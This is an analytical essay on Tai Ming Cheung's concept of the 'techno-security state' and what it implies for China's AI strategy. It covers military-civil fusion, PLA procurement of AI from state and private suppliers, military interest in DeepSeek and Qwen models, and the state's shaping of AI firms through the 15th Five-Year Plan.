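# Tai Ming Cheung's techno-security state and Chinese AI strategy

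## What Cheung means by a techno-security state

The political scientist Tai Ming Cheung uses the term "techno-security state" for a country whose leaders treat technological innovation as the main route to national security and organize much of the economy accordingly. He developed the idea in *Innovate to Dominate* (2022), a study of China under Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012. Cheung argues that Xi has combined technology policy, economic planning, the armed forces and domestic policing into a single project controlled by the party and, to a large extent, by Xi himself.

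Cheung is a professor at UC San Diego and directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. He came to the subject through journalism and business consulting in East Asia, and according to The Wire China, he has spent his career largely on how defence, economic and technological power fit together in China. He wrote little about AI in his early statements of the idea. The book came out shortly before ChatGPT, and in *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, Cheung (2022) lists AI as one of several emerging fields in which China might claim leadership, alongside 5G, quantum technology and biotechnology. Other people have inferred most of what the idea implies for Chinese AI companies.

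### The definition and its reach

In *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, Cheung (2022) defines a techno-security state as an "innovation-centered, security-maximizing regime" whose leaders put technological and military strength first. He uses this definition nearly everywhere. The leaders have these priorities because they take an expansive view of what national security requires, based on a heightened sense of threat and the influence of powerful domestic groups that want more security.

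A techno-security state puts innovation at the centre, so it has to create strategic technology itself or get others in the country to create it. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, Cheung makes the state's pivotal role in developing technology a core premise of the concept. A rich monarchy that feels threatened but imports its entire air force would presumably not qualify.

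In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, the security that such a regime maximises covers intelligence, internal security, cyber operations and surveillance as well as military power, so police camera networks are as much a part of Cheung's subject as missiles.

Cheung emphasises the perception of threat. He says explicitly that no single shock caused Xi's turn towards security and that China's actual situation in the early 2010s had not radically worsened. In 2012 the outgoing leader, Hu Jintao, was still telling the party that the balance of international forces favoured peace, but Xi saw much the same world as more threatening.

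The domestic coalitions are the least supported part of the definition, at least for China. In Cheung's account, Xi is nearly always the one who acts, and Cheung himself remarks that power in this system rests more in Xi's person than in institutions. Cheung writes that constituencies with security, protectionist and techno-nationalist interests "undoubtedly" welcomed Xi's 2020 plan to lean more on the domestic economy, but he offers no evidence of what they did to bring it about. *Back to the Future* (Cheung 2025) offers firmer evidence in the growing presence of defence-industry figures in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. But this could mean either that the defence industry is pushing Xi or that Xi is promoting engineers he finds useful.

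Cheung's definition of a techno-security state includes threat perception and pro-security coalitions, but he also uses threat perception to explain why China became one. If a country counts as a techno-security state only when its leaders feel threatened, then the finding that threatened leaders build such states is partly true by definition. The claim can be tested only in a weaker form, which is that spending, institutions and technology programmes should follow when the sense of threat rises. Cheung's history of China offers evidence on that.

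In *Innovate to Dominate* Cheung counts Victorian Britain, Nazi Germany, Israel and North Korea as techno-security states, along with China and the United States. This is a very mixed group. Victorian Britain had free trade and a small central government. North Korea has nuclear weapons but a wretched civilian economy, so if it belongs, "innovation-centered" can only mean that the state steers whatever inventive capacity it has towards security, not that innovation drives the economy as a whole. On that reading, most serious military powers of the industrial age would qualify.

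Some countries still fall outside the definition. Japan put growth first for most of its postwar boom and left much of its defence to the United States. China under Deng Xiaoping is at least a doubtful case, since its leaders deliberately ranked security below development. The label can therefore separate periods in one country's history, but it is much less useful for telling one great power from another. To learn anything about China in particular, one has to look at how techno-security states differ.

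### Five ways in which such states differ

In the book's introduction, Cheung offers five considerations for telling techno-security states apart: whether they are statist or anti-statist, whether their posture is offensive or defensive, whether their civilian and military sectors are integrated or compartmentalised, how self-sufficient they are, and how they cope with technological upheaval.

Cheung's most important contrast is between statist and anti-statist systems. The government directs technology from the top down in a statist system, while markets and private firms lead in an anti-statist one. China is overwhelmingly statist, with the party-state dominating ownership and management, while the American system grew out of a deep suspicion of big government. Cheung calls the divide "not completely black and white", since Washington has strong pro-statist forces and market forces have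 gained ground in China, though less in the security sector than elsewhere. He also distinguishes the two countries by how officials get firms to cooperate. American agencies offer rewards such as cost-sharing, which Cheung calls "governed interdependence". Chinese agencies have traditionally relied on administrative orders and penalties, which he calls "controlled interdependence".

Cheung places a looser Chinese method, which he calls "steered interdependence", between these. The state sets broad directions and raises money through financial markets. His example is the new whole-of-nation system, Xi's way of pooling state and market resources for selected core technologies. Cheung was unsure in 2022 whether this method would last, because Beijing had just cracked down on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

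Cheung thinks China's posture differs by region. According to The China Project's *China is the U.S.’s techno-security bogeyman*, a review of the book, he sees China moving in the Asia-Pacific from a defensive stance, which aims to preserve the status quo with domestic resources, to an offensive one, which seeks to revise the status quo and treats security as zero-sum. In the wider world, he still sees China as defensive. The United States, as the established power, is trying to preserve its dominance. Whether that makes it defensive depends on one's point of view, since export controls that protect an American lead look offensive from Beijing.

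China is more compartmentalised than the United States. Its civilian and defence economies developed separately, and in July 2022 Cheung judged that efforts to join them had "yet to make a significant impact". Chinese planners hoped to match the American level of integration within a decade or so. Cheung also criticised the United States, where rigid purchasing rules had cut the Pentagon off from many of the most inventive commercial firms.

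The two countries have different histories of self-sufficiency. The United States has led in technology since the Second World War and has had little interest in foreign know-how, a stance Cheung calls "techno-nationalist primacy". China has depended on foreign technology while trying to end that dependence. Xi wants original invention at home, but Cheung expects access to foreign technology to remain essential for a long time, because absorbing it is cheaper and less risky than original research.

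Unlike the other considerations, technological upheaval is more a test that all states face than a trait of any one state. When the leading technologies change quickly, an incumbent's accumulated advantages count for less, and a challenger can enter new fields on closer to equal terms. Cheung sees such an opening for China now. He leaves open whether a statist system can use it, which is the most pressing question in applying his framework to AI. He thinks the outcome depends on how well each system handles rapid and disruptive change.

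### Where the idea came from

Cheung studied China's arms industry before he turned to the state as a whole. His first book dealt with the Chinese military's business ventures in the 1990s. *Fortifying China* (2009) examined the struggle to build a modern defence economy. It argued that Chinese makers of conventional weapons suffered from an early dependence on Soviet technology and from barriers between institutions that should have worked together, a diagnosis Cheung kept in his later work.

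In 2009 he also began a research project on Chinese technology and innovation with money from Minerva, the US Defense Department's programme for university social science. *Forging China's Military Might* (2014), which he edited, came out of those years. It proposed a definition of defence innovation and a framework for assessing it, then applied them to China's navy, air force, missile industry and space programme. It placed China in the lower part of the world's second tier of arms producers, among the countries that adapt and modify other people's designs. Cheung was more alarmed, concluding that the scale and intensity of the Chinese effort had no parallel since the Cold War.

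*Innovate to Dominate* extends this inquiry from the defence industry to the state around it. Richard Bitzinger (2023), reviewing the book, calls it the product of a decade of Pentagon-funded research. Although readers may reasonably wonder whether the sponsor shaped the findings, some of them were unwelcome in Washington. Cheung argued that American officials had inflated China's fusion of military and civilian industry into a bogeyman, and he compared their broad export controls to "wielding a sledgehammer to fix an errant nail", as quoted by The China Project.

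In a note to his July 2022 brief, Cheung names four earlier books on technology and security in the development of states: *Scientists and the State* (1994), edited by Etel Solingen; Richard Samuels's *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994); Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000); and Linda Weiss's *America Inc.?* (2014).

Weiss's work is probably the closest to Cheung's. She argues that the American national security state, the cluster of defence, intelligence and research agencies that grew up in the Cold War, became a major sponsor of commercial technology. The title of her second chapter, *Rise of the National Security State as Technology Enterprise*, is nearly a definition of what Cheung studies. A later chapter covers "hybridization", the mixing of public and private bodies, which she connects with American hostility to big government. Cheung uses the word in the same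 sense, and he also uses "governed interdependence", a phrase Weiss used before him. He adds a comparison with China, where the party owns most of the apparatus.

Samuels's term techno-nationalism, from his work on Japan, refers to the belief that a nation's security depends on mastering technology at home. Bitzinger summarises the Japanese practice as indigenization (acquiring technology, often from abroad), diffusion (spreading it through domestic industry) and nurturing (building the capacity to develop it further). He sees the Chinese method of introducing, digesting, assimilating and re-innovating foreign technology (IDAR) as another case of techno-nationalism. The two approaches are similar, but acquiring technology is much harder for China because the United States opposes its efforts, whereas Japan had American protection.

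Two other traditions resemble Cheung's idea but don't appear in that note. One is the developmental state, which Chalmers Johnson described in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a book about the ministry that guided Japanese industry. Haggard (2015) points out in *The developmental state is dead* that Johnson started from the puzzle of Japan's extraordinarily rapid growth. Bryan Cheang, who writes on East Asian industrial policy, sets three conditions for such a state: interventionist policies, institutions able to carry them out, and a guiding set of ideas. Xi's China plainly meets the first condition and arguably the second. Its guiding ideas differ from those of Johnson's Japan because its leaders now rank security as high as growth or higher.

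The other tradition is the entrepreneurial state of the economist Mariana Mazzucato. She argues that governments have often taken the early risks in new technologies that private investors avoided, and that they should do so deliberately, in pursuit of public missions. Security can be such a mission, but so can health or the climate. Cheang criticises this programme in *Why mission-directed governance risks authoritarianism*, arguing that a state which consistently organises society around missions tends to end up with a single overriding one. That description fits Cheung's account of China fairly well.

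Cheung's techno-security state differs from the garrison state of Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist who warned in 1941 of a world in which "specialists on violence" would become the most powerful group in society. Cheung is connected to Lasswell through Friedberg, who asked why the United States did not become a garrison state in the Cold War and concluded that its anti-statism prevented it. China has no such tradition to restrain it, but it does not fit Lasswell's description because the party commands the soldiers, and political reliability is one of the qualities Xi most wants from his army.

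### From Mao to Xi

Cheung describes two versions of the Chinese techno-security state, separated by a long interval. Version 1.0 dates from Mao Zedong's rule. In the 1960s and 1970s, the state concentrated scarce scientists and money on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and a satellite, and succeeded, while the makers of conventional weapons kept struggling with Soviet designs. This was the prototype of what Cheung calls the selective authoritarian mobilization and innovation (SAMI) model, in which the state directs great resources at a few priority projects.

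Deng made economic growth the priority, and it remained so until Hu's time, while defence research suffered. By the 1990s, Cheung writes, the defence research system was in a spiralling decline and could produce only outdated weapons derived from foreign ones. In May 1999, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but few people in Beijing believed that. Cheung dates the revival of the techno-security state to the bombing. By the second half of the 2010s, China was building stealth fighters and large aircraft carriers.

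This sequence supports the testable form of Cheung's claim, since the sense of threat rose before the programmes began. It also complicates the idea that version 2.0 is Xi's creation. China's first stealth fighter made its maiden flight in January 2011, nearly two years before Xi took power. He inherited a military revival already well under way, and his contribution was to extend security thinking to the rest of the state.

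### The components of Xi's version

Cheung breaks version 2.0 into four lines of effort: a national security state, innovation-driven development, military strengthening and military-civil fusion.

The national security state rests on the Holistic National Security Outlook, a doctrine that Xi unveiled in April 2014. China's first formal national security strategy, issued the following year, is largely based on it. Xi had spent most of his career in provincial government and was haunted by the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the doctrine ranks internal dangers above external ones, political dangers above geostrategic ones, non-traditional threats above traditional ones and emerging threats above existing ones. It claims that China, which lived through American nuclear threats in the 1950s and border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969, now faces the most complicated internal and external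 conditions in its history. Cheung explains that Xi means the most complex dangers, not necessarily the gravest.

Xi responded with ideological discipline and a much larger apparatus for internal security and information control. He also gave security a higher place among national goals. In 2014 he told the new Central National Security Commission that security mattered as well as development, and he later called them "two wheels in the same driving mechanism".

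This ranking puts internal political dangers first, which seems at odds with Cheung's description of the perceived American threat as a "hugely powerful existential motivating factor" behind the whole enterprise. The two claims can be reconciled if they explain different parts of it. Fear of a Soviet-style collapse would account for the surveillance and the ideological campaigns, and fear of the United States would account for the missiles and the drive for self-reliance. Cheung does not quite make this distinction, but it matters for AI, which can serve both the police and the army.

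The Innovation-Driven Development Strategy is the economic component. It is meant to turn China from an imitator into a world-class original innovator by the first half of the 2030s, with the state directing and the market supporting. Its first stage, to 2020, advanced megaprojects begun under an earlier programme, including high-end chips, operating systems, 5G networks and the C919 airliner. The strategy's outline mentions defence briefly but repeatedly, which Cheung takes to mean that its drafters thought defence important but did not want to draw attention to it. One passage sets a goal of global leadership in defence technology by 2050. Cheung also identifies a programme of technologies for public security and "social governance" in the strategy, which connects it to Xi's domestic fears.

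Xi set the People's Liberation Army (PLA) a target of completing its mechanisation by 2020, which it largely met. It is to "basically" finish modernising by 2035 and become a world-leading force by mid-century.

Scholars disagree about how far this breaks with the past. In his book *Active Defense* (2019), the MIT political scientist Taylor Fravel counts only three major changes in China's military strategy since 1949, in 1956, 1980 and 1993. He treats the military strategic guidelines of 2014, the first under Xi, as an adjustment of the 1993 strategy. The official wording supports his view, since the task changed from winning "local wars under informatized conditions" to winning "informatized local wars".

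Cheung acknowledges that the amendment looks modest but thinks the guidelines as a whole mark a consequential change. He cites Senior Colonel Luo Derong, a PLA officer who wrote in 2017 that China should combine military struggle with political and diplomatic struggle, and who linked the guidelines to Xi's broader notion of security. Cheung also argues that the identity of China's main opponent has become clearer. In its 2015 defence white paper, the Chinese government referred to the United States mildly and indirectly, but in the 2019 edition it accused the United States of undermining global stability.

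The guidelines are classified, so both scholars have to rely on indirect evidence. Luo's article is relevant, though it is one officer's commentary. The 2019 white paper is weaker evidence because it reflects Beijing's thinking five years after the guidelines, when relations with Washington had soured. Fravel seems to have the better case on the narrow question of how the PLA planned to fight in 2014, but that doesn't refute Cheung's broader thesis. A state can keep its theory of war and still reorganise its economy, laboratories and police around security, and these are the changes Cheung most needs to establish.

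Military-civil fusion is supposed to link the other components by joining the civilian and defence economies into one system that serves both. It was a middling priority before Xi, who made it a national priority in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in January 2017. The strategy was approved in March 2018, but its text has never been published. Cheung suggests that Xi came to military-civil fusion gradually, after several years of work on security, the military and technology had shown him that he lacked a link between them.

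By September 2022 Cheung had added a fifth component, economic securitization, which means protecting supply chains, finance, food and energy from foreign pressure. He traces it to the late 2010s, and especially to the American sanctions of 2018 that crippled ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 showed Chinese leaders more fully what an economic war with the West might involve.

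## Military-civil fusion and the army's use of civilian AI

Military-civil fusion is the part of Cheung's framework most directly relevant to AI, because much of the technology the PLA wants comes from companies and universities outside the defence industry.

Military-civil fusion began as an idea before Xi took power. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces it to 1978, when Deng encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu introduced the term in 2007. Deng mainly wanted the arms makers to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi also wants the civilian economy to help the army.

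Military-civil fusion can work in two ways. The army can adopt civilian technology, and civilian firms can compete for military contracts. This competition should put pressure on state conglomerates that used to receive most major weapons orders without having to compete for them. It depends on the army letting newcomers bid, so Beijing has spent much of the past decade reforming military procurement, with mixed success.

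After Xi made fusion a national priority in 2015, officials promoted it publicly by issuing policy documents, holding trade fairs and encouraging open research on it, as Cheung (2023) recounts in *National Strategic Integration*. By the late 2010s, foreign governments saw fusion as a scheme for passing civilian know-how to the Chinese military. Cheung writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019. McFaul and colleagues agree that the term is now used less often but call the reasons unclear, and both accounts indicate that the policy continued.

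### National strategic integration

Cheung regards national strategic integration (NSI) as the successor to fusion. Xi first spoke of an "integrated national strategic system" in 2017, at a meeting of the fusion commission. Fusion joins the civilian and defence economies, while NSI is supposed to coordinate China's main economic, political, social and defence strategies and pool the resources of central and provincial governments and of state and private firms. Cheung calls it "bigger, bolder, and broader" than fusion. Beijing has issued no major policy document on NSI, so it is unclear what this means in practice. He Kun, a fusion expert at the PLA's National Defense University, has written that the fusion commission also designs and supervises the new system.

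Xi was a little more specific in March 2023, when he gave six priorities to military delegates at the National People's Congress. He wanted collaborative innovation on strategic projects, faster progress in emerging technologies, a more resilient defence industry, and larger strategic reserves and infrastructure. He also asked for better coordination between economic development and security, and for support for the PLA's goals for 2027, its centenary year.

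Cheung places AI under the priorities for innovation and emerging technologies, based on the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which lists AI among the fields for new national laboratories and among frontier technologies. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) names AI, semiconductors and quantum information among the most obvious candidates for integration. He expects the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023, to oversee the civilian side, and the fusion commission and military bodies to handle the rest. He doesn't discuss language models or the companies that make them.

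Cheung counted mentions of Xi's phrase in four national news outlets and on the defence ministry's website to show that NSI was gaining ground. He found an average of fewer than 20 a year from 2017 to 2021, then 127 between January and September 2023, and concluded that the idea was ready for implementation. The count shows that official media took up the phrase once Xi had used it in front of the army. But 127 mentions across five outlets in nine months is only about three a week, and a slogan can spread without any laboratory or budget changing. Mentions also reflect what Beijing is willing to advertise, and the term "fusion" nearly vanished from public use while the work went on. Cheung takes the early silence as a sign of secrecy and the later publicity as a sign of progress, so it is hard to see what pattern of mentions would have counted against his conclusion.

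### How far fusion has got

Cheung concludes in *Innovate to Dominate* that military-civil fusion remains modest. According to The China Project, he found that Chinese professionals typically spend their whole careers within one *xitong*, or self-contained system, and that China has done little to train people to work across the civilian and military sides. He also reports that weak institutions are a critical flaw. Poor coordination extends well beyond the army. His 2025 report describes a national innovation system in which scores of ministries and agencies compete. However, he credits China with advanced joint research facilities. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made a similar argument in a 2021 paper on the myths of fusion for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

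American politicians have often taken the opposite view. According to The China Project, Donald Trump believes that fusion pervades Chinese society and the economy. Emily de La Bruyère (2025), co-founder of the consultancy Horizon Advisory, defines fusion in a way that makes this belief easier to defend. In *Made in China 2025*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, she says that fusion is at a first level the exchange of technology and resources between civilians and the military, and at a further level the conversion of commercial and industrial position into "offensive power". She gives the example of graphite, a battery material. China produces about 80% of the world's supply, and when American graphite producers asked for duties on subsidised Chinese imports, American battery makers opposed the duties because they wanted the cheap Chinese graphite.

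If this kind of leverage counts as fusion, fusion is nearly everywhere in Chinese industry. Cheung could still be right, because China could dominate the graphite market and still have an army that struggles to buy software from a start-up. The actual disagreement is about the exchange between civilians and soldiers, and de La Bruyère's testimony doesn't cover AI, where the evidence on that exchange is unusually good. The army should still get most of its AI from its old suppliers if Cheung is right, whereas young private firms and civilian universities should be winning a large part of the work if fusion has gone deep.

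### Who sells AI to the army

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded and published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched by keyword, sorted the results with a language model, and checked a subset by hand. They counted as "AI-related" anything that supports the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so the collection includes speech recognition, drones, logistics systems and virtual reality.

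In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more, and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Total published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
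| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The contract data give some support to both sides of the dispute. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. But they received only about a quarter of the published contract value, while state-owned enterprises received more than 60%. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of military electronics, won 90. The most successful private firm, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system.

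Universities with no formal place in the defence sector also won many contracts. More than half of the research institutions' 423 contracts went to bodies other than the Academy and the "Seven Sons", the universities that work most closely with the army. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rates as low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles make sense of their surroundings. That contract is for applied military work and is the study's best evidence that the civilian and defence sectors are not fully separate.

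The label "nontraditional" rests on what companies say about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. One example of close ties is Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. Tengden sold a combat drone, the TB-001, to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a firm not owned by the state supplying a complete military system. The sale is a success for fusion, but the firm's expertise came from the old defence industry.

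The study's evidence of competition is weaker than it looks. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same rate as state-owned enterprises, and the study suggests that this challenges the usual view that state firms are sheltered from competition. But each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so many failed bids are missing. The figure also covers only organisations that had already won at least twice, which excludes start-ups that bid repeatedly and never won.

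The army does not publish its classified contracts. The public notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny sum compared with total military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The most sensitive work presumably goes to long-trusted suppliers, in which case the public notices overstate private firms' share. But a firm that does well in a public tender may later get contracts by invitation.

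The notices also cannot show that fusion policy caused any of this. Of the private suppliers in the sample, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was pushing fusion, but Chinese civilian technology was growing quickly anyway. McFaul and colleagues leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, the number of such awards published by the PLA rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

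In July 2022, Cheung judged that integration had yet to make a significant impact. For AI, that now looks like an underestimate, though his broader picture of a defence economy dominated by state conglomerates still matches where the money goes. AI is probably a favourable case for fusion, because a small company can write useful software without a shipyard or a missile range. Success in AI is therefore weak evidence about whether private firms can start building submarines or ballistic missiles.

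### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

The CSET notices end in December 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's language models spread through government and business. Since then, several groups have looked for signs that the PLA uses commercial models, but they have mostly found lists of what it wants to buy.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, reports dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Private companies won most of the resulting contracts. The documents are few for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* has since reported similar army requests to deploy models from DeepSeek,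 Alibaba and iFlytek.

Newer records appear in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the earliest, from October 2024, was a request for the Beijing company Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. In January 2026 the army sought servers for a command information system that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice in May named four model families that had to run without internet access, and one in July was for a model to help write medical records. The request closest to combat, also from July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and included support for "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

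There is less evidence of systems in actual use. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The unveiling does not show that any army unit relies on the vehicle. The PLA also invited bids in November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but DroneXL (2025) notes that Reuters could not confirm that anyone delivered them. Armed robot dogs from the private firm Unitree had already appeared in Chinese drills. The clearest case of actual use is in research. A senior designer at the Shenyang institute that develops naval fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek.

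Some Chinese military researchers also have doubts. Experts at an army artillery academy, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. The more compact V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes over-aggressive target assignments. Other evaluators complain of small test samples and results they could not reproduce on a strained network. These criticisms concern models from early 2025, and better ones have come out since. Still, the criticisms suggest that at least part of the PLA is testing models before buying them.

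Even firm proof that the army runs DeepSeek or Qwen models would be limited evidence of fusion. The developers of both publish their models' weights, the numerical values learned in training, so anyone can download a model and run it on a private network. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that it uses customised Qwen models for customer support and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. The PLA could do the same, and would then benefit from the civilian economy without any of the institutions that Cheung says China lacks.

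Direct contact between a developer and the army would be better evidence. The House committees report that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu may be working for the bureau, or the bureau may just be a customer that visits often.

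Chinese military researchers also use foreign AI. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train systems for defence purposes, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Some of this research may never be deployed. Still, it fits the method of absorbing and reworking foreign technology that Cheung has long described, and it suggests that the army's researchers will use any model they find useful, regardless of who makes it.

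### The security coalition after the purges

Cheung's strongest evidence that a pro-security coalition supports Xi's policies was the 24-member Politburo chosen in 2022. He counted four members with defence ties: the former aerospace executive Ma Xingrui, General Zhang Youxia, and two officials with defence-industry backgrounds, Zhang Guoqing and Yuan Jiajun.

The party has since expelled both Ma and Zhang Youxia. The authorities announced an investigation of Ma on 3 April 2026, as Caixin's *Aerospace Pioneer Turned Politburo Member Ensnared in China's Anti-Graft Sweep* (2026) reported that day, and the party expelled him on 30 June. Caixin's *Former Politburo Member Ma Xingrui Expelled From Party, Faces Criminal Prosecution* (2026) lists the charges against him, which include lying to investigators and manipulating promotions for personal gain. Zhang was first vice-chairman of the Central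 Military Commission and thus China's highest-ranking general. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the leadership decided to expel him on 21 September and sent his case to military prosecutors.

Zhang Guoqing and Yuan Jiajun had not been purged as of mid-July. CTV News' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in anti-corruption campaign* reported that three Politburo members had been purged. The two besides Ma were generals.

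If the defence industry and the army formed a coalition strong enough to push Xi, one would expect it to protect its leading members, or at least to make removing them politically damaging for him. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told CTV News that Ma's expulsion underscored Xi's dominance. Nye (2026) goes further, describing a return to the court politics of Mao's time in which Xi purges even his allies. In their official statement on Zhang, the authorities accuse him of forming "self-serving cliques", which would be a kind of network, but the conduct they describe is trading promotions for bribes. They mention no dispute over how much China should spend on weapons or technology.

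The purges weaken the claim that a security coalition drives the state, though they don't show that Xi has lost interest in security. The army was advertising for its DeepSeek cyber range in July 2026, when its highest-ranking general was already under investigation. The policy seems to depend more on Xi than on the men he promoted to carry it out. Cheung comes close to this reading in his 2025 report, which treats the arrival of techno-security officials in the Politburo as a sign of tighter central oversight. To show that a security coalition drives the state, he would need a case in which defence interests won something Xi had resisted.

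## How the state directs and regulates AI companies

Cheung uses the SAMI model to explain how the state gets laboratories and companies to build the technologies Xi prioritises. He derives the model from "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era strategic weapons programme.

### From selective to strong

Mao's China had the resources for only a few such projects. The party's top leaders ran them directly, through a Central Special Commission from 1962, and could send people and materials wherever they were needed. Cheung adds that, while the rest of Chinese science mostly copied, the weapons scientists could not get foreign technology and had to invent much of what they used. Their inventions largely stayed in the laboratory, and China produced few of the weapons they designed.

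The bomb suited this method unusually well because the state was the only customer and other countries had already shown that it could be built. An AI company has many possible customers and often has to guess which line of research will work.

In his 2025 report, Cheung changes the first word of the model's name from "Selective" to "Strong", arguing that selectivity stopped being a core feature once China began a wide range of advanced weapons programmes after the Belgrade bombing. Bitzinger had already summed up the 2022 book's account of Xi's version as "everything is a priority". He seems to have meant this only as a summary, but it shows how the model loses explanatory power without selectivity, which helped explain how a poor country built a bomb. "Strong" describes what Xi wants China to become and explains very little about how it might get there. Bitzinger himself worries that Xi's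 tight personal control could discourage technological risk-taking, including in AI.

Xi returned to something like Mao's arrangements in 2023, when the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission. The commission replaced four government groups and decides on national research tasks and major projects. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, Xi's former chief of staff. Outsiders can see little of its work on AI. The science minister, Yin Hejun, said in 2024 that the new arrangements had sped up work on AI and several other fields. But Cheung could find only one major project approved by the commission that officials had announced, and it concerned minerals deep underground.

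The new whole-of-nation system is the mobilising part of version 2.0. A party resolution of September 2022 gave markets the decisive role in allocating resources, while the government organises work on bottlenecks. The main instrument is the innovation consortium, a team of firms, universities and research institutes. The central government has about two dozen, nearly all elite "national teams". State agencies choose the members of these teams, which can include private companies, and put a state-owned enterprise in charge. Cheung's examples of the consortia's fields are industrial software, advanced materials and computing power networks, and do not include language models. Provinces and companies have set up thousands of looser consortia, mostly for commercial reasons.

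### DeepSeek as the hard case

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, began outside this system. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran, and no state-owned enterprise led the work.

Chinese public universities trained most of DeepSeek's researchers, but every technology firm in the country benefits from those universities. The computing power came from High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the US government restricted their sale in 2022. There is no public sign that DeepSeek's early models depended on a state grant or order.

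Political attention came later, when Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting in January 2025, just as DeepSeek released its R1 model. Xi received him and other entrepreneurs the next month. That April the government issued a national safety standard for generative AI. CSET's English translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists DeepSeek among the drafting organisations.

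The SAMI model therefore explains little about DeepSeek's rise. It better explains what followed, when officials and the army adopted a product that already worked. Cheung built the model to explain strategic programmes and has not claimed that it accounts for DeepSeek. His idea of "steered interdependence", in which the state sets only broad directions, fits the company better. Even that may exaggerate the state's role, because nobody appears to have steered the hedge fund behind DeepSeek into language models.

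Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, that DeepSeek's decision to publish its model weights was a commercial bet that happens to serve state goals. A company short of computing power can reasonably give its models away and compete on efficiency. DeepSeek also released its R1 model more than a year before the plan endorsed open-source AI, so the planners may have been following the company on this point.

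### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets out policy to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The plan's "AI+" programme is meant to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the means include national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and shared collections of training data. For more general AI, the planners only encourage researchers to explore "development pathways".

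Much of this works through prices. According to Sun, the Finance Ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when agencies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to domestic chips before the plan was final, because public contracts increasingly required it. Sun concludes that the state "is not directing firms to build specific models". Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, finds that the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners on state-funded projects. This approach is very different from that of the Central Special Commission.

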